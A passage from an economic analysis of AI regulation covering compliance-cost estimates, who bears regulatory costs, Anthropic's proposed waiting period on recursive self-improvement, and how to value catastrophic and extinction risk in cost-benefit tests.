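Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, checked the official estimates of compliance hours in a different way. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a covered company and asked each how long the work would take.

| Hours per business | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
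|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18 to 36 | 40 to 150 | 150 to 240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |

Rinehart concludes that the official figures are probably too low, especially for the later years. That may be right, because all three language models agree about the later years and companies tend to find that compliance work continues. But the models were playing compliance officers and have never done the job, and no record of actual hours exists to check their answers against. For the first year of automated decisions, the highest answer is nine times the lowest. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a gut check.

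The dollar totals are less useful than the hours. Using the official hours, Rinehart puts the ten-year cost of risk assessments and automated decisions at roughly $22 billion to $35 billion, while the agency estimated $9.7 billion for its entire original package. Rinehart's figures match the result of adding up ten years of costs and then counting that sum again in each of the ten years. Without the repeated counting, Claude's and Grok's hour estimates for risk assessments imply a cost of $5 billion to $8 billion over the decade, not the $47 billion to $74 billion that Rinehart reports. That is still about six times the cost implied by the official hours if every covered business has to comply.

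The official estimates of hours also have little evidence behind them. Behnke and colleagues estimated the time for automated decisions using their own understanding of how the new duties compared with others they had asked industry experts about. In 2025 the agency cut the hours for audits by 25% and for risk assessments by 10% based on its "knowledge and expertise". Federal agencies' estimates are no better. In a 2018 review cited by Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 estimates of paperwork burdens. Agencies had not converted hours into dollars in 76 of them. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Official estimates are poor, but with errors in both directions, it's hard to say that they are biased.

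### Rules aimed at frontier developers

Official figures for frontier developers are much more limited. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report to it quarterly on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Rinehart reports that the department expected the survey to take a total of 5,000 hours a year and cover between zero and 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Several business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the real burden would be much higher. One executive, whose company makes payment systems for shops, guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

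Even the highest of those guesses is about $12 million a year for 15 companies, a small sum for firms that spend billions on computing. So the argument over hours could hardly have settled whether the rule was worthwhile, which depended on how the government would use the information. Nobody put a dollar value on that use. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

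That same month the department issued a rule on exports of AI chips, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. American chipmakers would have lost sales, and buyers abroad would have had to wait or go without. Both effects would have been larger than the paperwork, though a US assessment would normally leave out the foreign buyers' losses. The intended benefit was a safer lead over China, which is very hard to put a dollar value on. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of its requirements were to take effect.

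The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, published with the proposal in 2021, dealt with companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is about 5% to 9% of the system's price. Users would also pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year for staff to oversee the system. The Commission described the benefits, which were greater safety, better protection of fundamental rights and more trust in AI, without quantifying them.

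Critics disputed these estimates on similar grounds to California's. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, claimed in 2021 that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had treated far too much AI as high-risk, when the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of applications to qualify. They also objected that it had assumed no companies already tested their products or kept records.

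That assessment did not cover the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, the part of the act that matters most to frontier developers, because they were added later. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed waiting for a detailed impact assessment before deciding how the act's requirements should apply to such systems. The final law imposed the duties directly, without an official estimate of their costs or the harm they would prevent.

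In November 2025, the Commission proposed to loosen its digital laws. It claimed that the Digital Omnibus package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and that lighter paperwork for smaller companies under the AI Act would save at least €225 million a year. It published a staff analysis instead of a full impact assessment. The claimed savings put no monetary value on the longer wait that job applicants and borrowers will face for some of the act's safeguards.

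In Britain, the consultancy Frontier Economics studied the costs of AI regulation for businesses in 2023, when the government planned to leave AI to its existing regulators. The American states that wrote frontier AI laws had even less information about costs. California's legislators had figures only for the state's own spending. Neither they nor the legislatures of New York and Illinois had to weigh costs against benefits, although Illinois added outside audits, probably the most expensive requirement in the three laws.

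| Document | What it priced | For whom | What it left in words or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's assessment of its privacy rules, 2024, revised 2025 | Staff time and audits; avoided cybercrime | Covered businesses | Less discrimination, transparency, control over data; costs passed on to consumers; slower use of AI |
| US Commerce Department reporting proposal, 2024 | 5,000 hours a year, with no dollar figure | 0 to 15 companies | What the government would gain from the reports |
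| European Commission's assessment of the AI Act, 2021 | Compliance, verification and oversight, per system | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Safety, fundamental rights, trust |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Nothing | Nobody | Everything |
| Digital Omnibus proposal, 2025 | Savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, across all the digital laws it amends | Mostly businesses | Protection that people lose or get later |
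| California Senate analysis of SB 53, 2025 | State staff, planning for a computing cluster, court time | The state government | Developers' costs; avoided catastrophes |

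## Who bears the costs of an AI rule in the end

Most official assessments of AI rules estimate only what compliance will cost the regulated businesses. But a business can respond by raising prices, holding down pay or accepting lower profits, so its customers, workers or owners may end up bearing the cost. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence.

Who bears the costs of a rule does not change its net benefits, but it does affect total welfare, because a dollar is worth more to some people than to others.

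### How a cost reaches the customer

Suppose a rule obliges developers to screen every conversation for signs of misuse, which costs them $2 a month for each of 50 million subscribers, or $1.2 billion a year. The pass-through rate is the share of a per-customer cost that ends up in the price. In a competitive market it depends on two elasticities, the percentages by which sellers and buyers change the amount they sell or buy when the price changes by 1%:

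pass-through rate = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If subscribers can easily do without the product, the demand elasticity might be 3 and the supply elasticity 1, so developers would pass on a quarter of the cost through higher prices. If subscribers rely on the product for their work, and developers can easily use their computers for other things, the elasticities might be 1 and 4, and developers would pass on 80%.

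| | Subscribers leave easily | Subscribers are stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rate | 25% | 80% |
| Rise in monthly price | $0.50 | $1.60 |
| Paid by subscribers each year | $300 million | $960 million |
| Paid by developers' owners and staff | $900 million | $240 million |
| Cost in the official total | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The table ignores subscribers who cancel. If the typical subscriber has an income of $50,000 and the typical owner $200,000, and doubling income halves the value of an extra dollar, then a $1 loss to a subscriber hurts as much as a $4 loss to an owner. Measured in owners' dollars, the burden is $2.1 billion in the first case and about $4.1 billion in the second.

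The formula assumes many competing sellers, but frontier AI has only a few. A monopolist with a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a per-customer cost, and with other demand curves the share can be higher or lower. For AI, the share probably depends most on whether rivals face the same cost. If one developer has to screen conversations and the others don't, it loses customers when it raises its price, so its owners absorb most of the cost. If all the frontier developers have to screen, customers can only pay more, use less, or switch to a model the rule doesn't cover.

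Most of the duties in the frontier AI laws impose fixed costs. A safety framework costs about the same to write for 1 million subscribers as for 100 million. A developer that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to change it when a fixed cost rises, so its owners pay at first. Customers pay later if the cost reduces the number of companies training models and the remaining ones can charge more. Would-be competitors that never start also bear some of the cost, which no assessment counts.

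Staff can gain or lose from an AI rule. A researcher whom other companies would readily hire won't accept lower pay to cover the cost of an audit. Auditors and safety testers may well earn more because of the rule.

### Why transfers drop out of the total

When a rule makes a developer pay a novelist $3,000, the novelist gains $3,000 and the developer loses $3,000, so the payment adds nothing to the sum of gains and losses. Analysts therefore report it separately as a transfer and leave it out of the net benefits. Otherwise, an agency could count only the recipients and present any subsidy as a benefit, and an industry could count only the payers and present any tax as a cost to the country. The net benefits then include only what the rule uses up, such as lawyers' time, and what it creates or destroys.

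A payment cancels out in a cost-benefit analysis only if both the payer and the recipient have standing. Circular A-4 treats payments to foreigners as costs, so a licence fee from an American developer to a French publisher would count in full against the rule.

The argument against the convention is that moving money is sometimes the purpose of a policy. *Reforming regulation*, Leiserson's October 2026 proposal for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, makes this argument about tax rules and benefit programmes such as Social Security. Because transfers cancel out in the analysis but paperwork costs do not, a rule that raises revenue or expands benefits will usually show a net cost. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by certain large partnerships, and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration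 moved to reverse one part, the only economic effect in its analysis was a $163 million saving in compliance costs for businesses.

The $100 billion in revenue is for the whole initiative, not only the reversed part. But if that part accounted for only 1% of the revenue, the Treasury would lose about $1 billion, six times the saving that the analysis reported.

Leiserson would end the cost-benefit requirement and OIRA's substantive review for such rules, which made up about half of the rules subject to review between 2002 and 2023. Agencies would still publish an analysis but choose its form. Tax rules, Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, the health insurance marketplaces and food assistance would be exempt, and agencies could propose further exemptions rule by rule.

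This argument is persuasive for a tax rule, which is almost entirely a transfer, but it would apply to few AI rules. A rule that sets royalties for training data might qualify for an exemption, but an audit requirement or a waiting period uses up real resources, which the usual total helps measure. For rules that both transfer money and use up resources, it makes more sense to keep the total and give the transfer equal prominence.

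### Wages, protected profits and training data

**Wages.** An insurer pays a clerk $50,000 a year to process claims. An AI system can do the work for $10,000, and the clerk's next-best job pays $35,000. After the switch, the insurer and its customers gain $40,000 a year and the clerk loses $15,000. The analyst treats $15,000 of the gain as a transfer from the clerk and reports a net benefit of $25,000. The analyst then records a rule that delays the switch by a year as a $25,000 cost, without showing the $15,000 that the clerk keeps. In the invented table for a 90-day waiting period, the same treatment would remove the workers' row and leave the total at −$2 billion.

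If the clerk is out of work all year instead, the loss is up to $50,000 and the switch causes a net loss that year. Idle labour is a real cost, so an assessment that assumes quick re-employment will count too much of the damage as a transfer.

**Protected profits.** Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a new rival would have pushed the price down to $18, which just covers the cost of serving a customer. A rule with high fixed costs keeps the rival out. Existing customers then pay $240 million a year more, which is a transfer to the incumbent's owners. Another million people would have subscribed at $18 but won't at $20. If each loses $1 a month of value on average, the net loss to society is $12 million a year. The official total includes the $12 million but omits the $240 million, which is the larger loss to customers.

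The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that such transfers also have a cost, because companies spend money to win and keep them. An incumbent that expects to gain $240 million a year from a rule can afford to lobby heavily for it, which takes lobbyists away from productive work.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If a regulation had required the same payment, a standard analysis would have listed the $1.5 billion as a transfer and counted only the legal and administrative work as a cost. This is correct for books that already exist, since paying for them now can't cause them to be written. For future books, it leaves out a benefit, since payment gives authors a reason to write, and a cost, since a higher price for data may lead developers to train on less of it.

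Authors who ask for payment mostly argue that they are owed the money, not that it will lead to more books. An analysis that treats the payment as a transfer that cancels out can estimate what the licensing system would cost to run, but it can't determine whether the authors are right.

### Large firms, small firms and the thresholds

The best evidence on how the burden varies with company size comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente of Oxford University (2022) compared companies more and less exposed to EU customers before and after that date, using data from 61 countries and 34 industries. Exposed companies lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were relatively unaffected. Profits fell by more than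 sales, which suggests that companies passed on only part of the cost to customers, though fixed compliance costs would produce the same pattern.

Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied companies' data use with seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The economists estimate that this is equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data, with large differences between firms and industries.

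A study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg shows one way that large suppliers can gain. They tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of that change had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. None of these studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained.

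The GDPR is an imperfect guide to frontier AI laws because it has no general exemption for small companies. Costs may be distributed differently under rules that do exempt them. Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang estimated from occupational records that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory tasks. They found that this share rises with firm size, peaks at around 500 employees and then falls. Exemptions for small firms would help explain why medium-sized firms bear the heaviest relative burden.

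California's SB 53 should spare startups but weigh most heavily on the smallest companies it covers. Suppose that its duties for large frontier developers cost $10 million a year. A developer with $490 million in revenue would avoid them, one with $510 million would pay about 2% of its revenue, and one with $10 billion would pay 0.1%. The exemption also affects who pays in the end, because a large developer that competes with exempt companies has less room to raise its prices.

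A fixed computing threshold covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so a bill that uses computing power alone would need regular updating. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objected to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. He said it would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, and would eventually cover much smaller companies. Current prices support his concern. On a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. Reaching SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million by the same calculation, and the law's revenue test protects small companies even when that price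 falls.

### If AI makes compliance cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that the gap in compliance burden between large and small firms may shrink by itself. The two legal scholars say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect future systems to run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. Suppose a duty costs every company $10 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million and 0.1% for one that takes in $10 billion. If AI cuts the cost by four-fifths, the shares fall to 2% and 0.02%.

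One proposal, "automatability triggers", would bring a rule into force only once AI had cut the cost of complying with it below a set level. This seems sensible for privacy notices or routine reporting. It suits frontier safety rules less well, because a system that can evaluate dangerous models without help may itself be one of the models that needs evaluating, and the rule would take effect at about the same time as the danger appeared.

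O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some costs will remain. They distinguish paperwork costs from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product, and from opportunity costs, the value of whatever a company would otherwise have done with its resources. A delay, such as a 60-day wait, is mostly an opportunity cost, and better software doesn't shorten it.

### A delay for one company or for all of them

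On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on the pace of the frontier, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Full recursive self-improvement means AI that builds its own successors without human involvement. The speed limit is a waiting period, set "at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

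The restriction applies to research, so customers could buy a finished model at once, without the 90-day wait before release in the hypothetical rule. They would feel the delay only when the next models arrived later than they otherwise would have.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The owners of OpenAI and Google gain most of what Anthropic's owners lose this way, and customers can buy from whichever company is ahead. A voluntary delay is therefore largely a transfer between shareholders. The public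 loses little from it, but also gains little protection if rivals carry on at full speed.

A shared delay works more like a cost that every producer faces. No American developer falls behind another, and much more of the cost reaches customers, who have no faster supplier to switch to.

| Group | One company waits | Every US developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the company that proposed it | Lose part of their lead | Keep their place, earn later revenue later |
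| Owners of US rivals | Gain ground | Bear the same delay |
| Customers | Barely notice | Get better later models months later |
| Workers whom those models would replace | Barely notice | Keep their pay for longer |
| Foreign developers | Gain a little ground | Gain more |

The size of the effect on workers depends on how much a waiting period slows AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median estimate, a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. The six-week training delay alone would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026),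 in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by four months. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Because both results come from the same forecasting model, they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

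On those figures, a worker who would have lost $30,000 a year in pay to automation keeps about $10,000 from a four-month delay. The employer and its customers lose at least that much, and a standard analysis would offset the worker's gain against their loss.

Critics suspect that the proposal mainly serves the company that made it. Amodei had first called for a slowdown in September, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in the plan "functions like a moat". A leader that persuades the government to slow everyone down keeps its position without paying to defend it.

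Amodei anticipated part of this in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He mentions there that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to a company's own advantage. In his November essay, he replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers that record mixed. The content of the proposal is better evidence against the accusation. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, federal law would be a floor that states could exceed, and companies that followed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company trying to shield itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

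Whether the waiting period helps the leader depends on how the rule is worded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The company with the best model therefore has the most to lose from leaving it idle. Anthropic's own commitment covers only models that advance the frontier. A law written that way would narrow the gap, because the leader would have to wait while a follower could immediately use a new model that only caught up. A law that made every large developer wait after every new model would preserve the gap. The charge of building a moat applies more to the other principles, since risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that weigh more on a smaller company.

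Share prices are one way to measure incidence, because they should fall if owners expect to bear a cost. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise gives no sign that investors expected to bear the cost of the delay, but one morning's trading in a company that had gone public earlier that month is very weak evidence.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) rejects the distinction between voluntary and shared delay, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should delay whatever its competitors do. In Häggström's view, Amodei violates this principle by being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless rivals do the same. If the danger is as large as Häggström believes, the loss to Anthropic's owners is trivial by comparison. The objection is weaker if rivals would reach the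 same point a few weeks later, because the owners' loss would then bring the public very little benefit.

A delay that binds only American companies lets Chinese companies gain on them, much as a voluntary delay lets OpenAI gain on a company that waits. Amodei thinks the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

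## Catastrophic risk and whose lives are counted

So far, the hypothetical 90-day waiting period has protected people only against lost wages and fraud. Supporters of a real waiting period would want it mainly to make a disaster less likely, and agencies have a standard way to put a monetary value on that reduction in risk.

Cost-benefit analyses use the value of a statistical life, which US officials set at the same figure for rich and poor. *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) gives the Department of Transportation's 2021 figure as $11.8 million, which is $13 million or more after inflation. Suppose a rule cuts the chance that everyone dies by one in a million. Among 340 million Americans, it prevents 340 expected deaths, worth about $4.4 billion at $13 million each. This assumes that the average American would pay $13 for the rule.

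The waiting period failed the compensation test by $2 billion a year. If it also cut the yearly chance of everyone's death by one in two million, it would gain $2.2 billion and pass. But the delay could also lead to deaths. About 750,000 Americans die in any 90 days. If the delayed model would have prevented one in 2,000 of those deaths, the delay would lead to about 380 more deaths, a loss of nearly $5 billion, and the rule would fail again. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely, and in these examples each is larger than the $2 billion shortfall.

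### What a foreign life counts for

The analyst also has to settle standing, which means whose gains and losses count at all.

| Whose lives count | Value of a one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|
| Americans, at $13 million each | $4.4 billion |
| All 8.2 billion people, at $13 million each | $107 billion |
| All 8.2 billion people, valued by local income | about $17 billion |

The last row assumes that willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income. Average income outside the United States is roughly an eighth of the American average, so a foreign life counts for about $1.6 million.

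Valuing lives by income has caused a diplomatic row before. In 1995 a draft chapter for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a rich country at ten times a death in a poor one. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and the panel dropped it during review. Bressler and Heal calculate that applying the approach consistently would count one Belgian death as much as 89 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

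The method is appropriate when the same people bear the risk and get the benefit, because their own trade-off should count. Cass Sunstein, who later headed OIRA, argued in 2004 that a government shouldn't force people to buy safety at a price they would refuse. An aid agency that assessed Congolese roads with a German value of life would build almost none, because the expected traffic deaths would outweigh everything the Congolese gain from a road.

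Bressler and Heal show that this reasoning fails for greenhouse gases. Americans who burn fuel get the energy, while people in Niger bear part of the damage, and no world tax authority redistributes the gains to compensate them. They compare this with a notorious 1991 World Bank memo, which called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in low-wage countries impeccable. Under that proposal, a poor country could at least set a price or refuse the waste, but nobody offers to pay it for a warmer climate.

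Frontier AI falls between road safety and climate change in how it distributes benefits and risks. People in Kinshasa can use a model trained in California and share some of the benefit. But they can't vote on California's rules or decline the risk of a catastrophe that starts there, so a low local value of life doesn't reflect a tradeoff they chose. But an assessment that counts them as possible victims should also count them as users who would wait longer for a cheap medical assistant.

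Bressler and Heal prefer to measure everything by willingness to pay and then weight each dollar by income. This method counted both subscribers' lives equally in the example of medical assistants. At η = 1, the weighting raises the value of the foreign life from $1.6 million back to $13 million. At η = 1.4, a foreign life would count for more than twice an American one, which few governments would accept. Unlike the US method, this method also weights the price rises and delays that poor people bear.

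A stricter follower of Kaldor would object to any such adjustment, even for differences in the cost of living. Suppose a policy gives Germans €1 million and costs the Congolese €1.5 million, adjusted for local prices. At market exchange rates, the Congolese lose €0.83 million, so the Germans could compensate them in full and still gain. The policy therefore passes the compensation test even though its adjusted losses exceed its gains. Bressler and Heal conclude that only money people can actually exchange is consistent with the test, and that this is a reason to distrust the test for global risks.

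US practice avoids most of these questions by counting only Americans. Bressler and Heal knew of no US regulatory assessment that had put a dollar value on deaths abroad, and they expected the official estimate of climate damage to set the precedent. As an example of a rule that would follow, they gave safety standards for laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, where a leak could start a pandemic. Safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons also raise the question of whether to count deaths abroad.

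### Where prices for small risks stop working

No payment can compensate someone who has died, so analysts price the risk of death in advance. Paying people $13 each to bear a one-in-a-million risk makes sense, and most of them would accept a higher risk on a long drive. The method becomes problematic when analysts scale that price up proportionally for a large risk.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American who consumes about $40,000 a year, a ratio of 6. The table applies that ratio, with η = 2, to someone who faces a single risk of dying now. Payments are a share of the person's yearly consumption for the rest of their life.

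| Chance of death | Official method | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No sum is enough |

The official method works well for a 1% risk, but it values a 20% risk at more than the person has, because it ignores the limit that wealth puts on willingness to pay. With these assumptions, no amount of money compensates for a risk above one in seven, so the compensation test would fail if a developer imposed one, however rich the winners became. At η = 1 some sum is always enough, though compensating for a 50% risk would take about 400 times the person's present consumption.

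The trade-offs people make with their own lives also don't account for the loss of everyone else. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job is thinking about their own death, in a world where their children and their town carry on. Jones notes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each individual faces the same risk in both cases.

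### Discounting across generations

Future people can't say what they would pay to avoid a risk, and the discount rate largely decides how much they count. At 3% a year, $1 of harm a century from now counts as about 5 cents today, and at 7% as about a tenth of a cent. Agencies partly offset this for deaths by raising the value of a life as the country gets richer. If incomes and the value of a life both grow by 2% a year, a death in a hundred years counts for 38% of a death today at the 3% rate, and for less than 1% at the 7% rate.

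One common justification for discounting is a formula that economists credit to Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure impatience and g is the growth rate of consumption. With η = 1.4 and growth of 2%, the second term, ηg, is 2.8% alone. It gives our descendants' dollars less weight because our descendants will be richer, and the same reasoning gives a rich person's dollars less weight today. An official who accepts a discount rate on these grounds has accepted that the value of a dollar falls with income.

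If a catastrophe leaves the survivors poorer than people are now, g in the formula is negative, and their dollars should count for more than ours. A fixed discount rate of 3% or 7% instead treats them as if they would be richer than we are.

None of this covers people who would never be born. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, think the worst part of an extinction would be the loss of all the generations that could have existed. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that if a government based policy on that premise, almost any sacrifice by the living would be worth a tiny reduction in extinction risk, including deep cuts to Social Security and medical care. Voters would vote out a government that tried this.

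### Jones on growth against extinction

Jones's simplest model has one decision, which is how long to run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After T years, survivors consume e^(0.1T) times as much as today, and the chance that they have survived is e^(−0.01T). Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly extinction risk

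The right-hand side is 10 and the left-hand side is 6 today. For η of 1 or more, the left-hand side rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less utility and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when the left-hand side reaches 10. The rows below for η of 1, 2 and 3 come from Jones, and the row for 1.4, the value in the withdrawn US guidance, uses the same formula.

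| η | Value of $1 to someone on $20,000, compared with someone on $200,000 | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 9.6 | 2.6-fold | 9% |
| 2 | 100 times | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

The same parameter, η, sets both income weights and the tolerable risk of extinction. Someone who wants strong weights for the poor because money matters much less to the rich should also be very cautious about gambling lives for growth. At η = 0, where unweighted dollar totals count everyone's welfare equally, it is never optimal for the model's planner to stop, and the accepted risk approaches certainty. An agency that adds up unweighted dollars could reply that attitudes to risk and comparisons between people are separate matters. It would then have to explain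 why a dollar is worth less to a person as they grow richer, but not worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

Jones says that the 1% is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. At 2% a year, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is below 6, so the planner should shut the AI down at once at every η in the table.

A second model uses a single risk of extinction at the AI's launch instead of a yearly figure, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for a given benefit. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

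| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At η = 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7% risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify much more risk, because years of life gained and lost are measured in the same units. If Jones discounts the future less and AI brings only infinite consumption, the tolerable risk at η = 2 falls from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 91%, because more people in every later generation live longer. A planner who cares about the future could therefore accept very little risk or a great deal, depending on how much they guess AI will reduce mortality.

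The case for accepting high risks also depends on whether the economy can keep growing without advanced AI. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow this slower but safer growth and finds that it weakens the case.

These models assume that everyone's consumption rises by the same percentage, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. Jones points out that poorer people would accept more risk, since extra income means more to them. At η = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want 11 years of AI growth and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average would want to stop today. But the poorer person's choice depends on their own consumption growing 10% a year. A clerk whose pay falls because of AI bears the full risk and gets none of the growth, so under the model no risk is worth taking for that clerk.

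### How much to spend on prevention

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. The benchmark is Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

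Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which money can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. With η = 2 and no value placed on future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with the uncertain figures drawn at random, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it.

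Those figures come from ranges that Jones chose, and they give little guidance on how much to spend. The effectiveness of the spending is the least certain input, since there is no record of money reducing extinction risk. Jones also models a single representative consumer, which leaves out who would pay. An equal charge of 15.8% of GDP per head would be about $13,000 for each person, which someone living on $20,000 could not afford and would not choose to pay.

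Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal and defend it with the government's own method. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

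They then estimate that a set of precautions would cost at most $400 billion and assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. At a low value of $7 million a life, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% over ten years. About $517 billion of the discounted benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits exceed the cost without counting foreigners or future people, or weighting by income.

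The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the precautions would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds like ours, and they judge that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems reasonable, but it is only a judgement. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, which the cost of Covid-19 separately justifies, and about $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The calculation is therefore good evidence for a budget of that kind, but much weaker evidence for a rule that delays AI, whose costs would not appear in a budget.

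Whose lives are counted still affects how much risk reduction is justified. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut in risk. It would fail a cost-benefit test for the United States alone on their conservative figures, but would pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### The old, the ill and the cost of waiting

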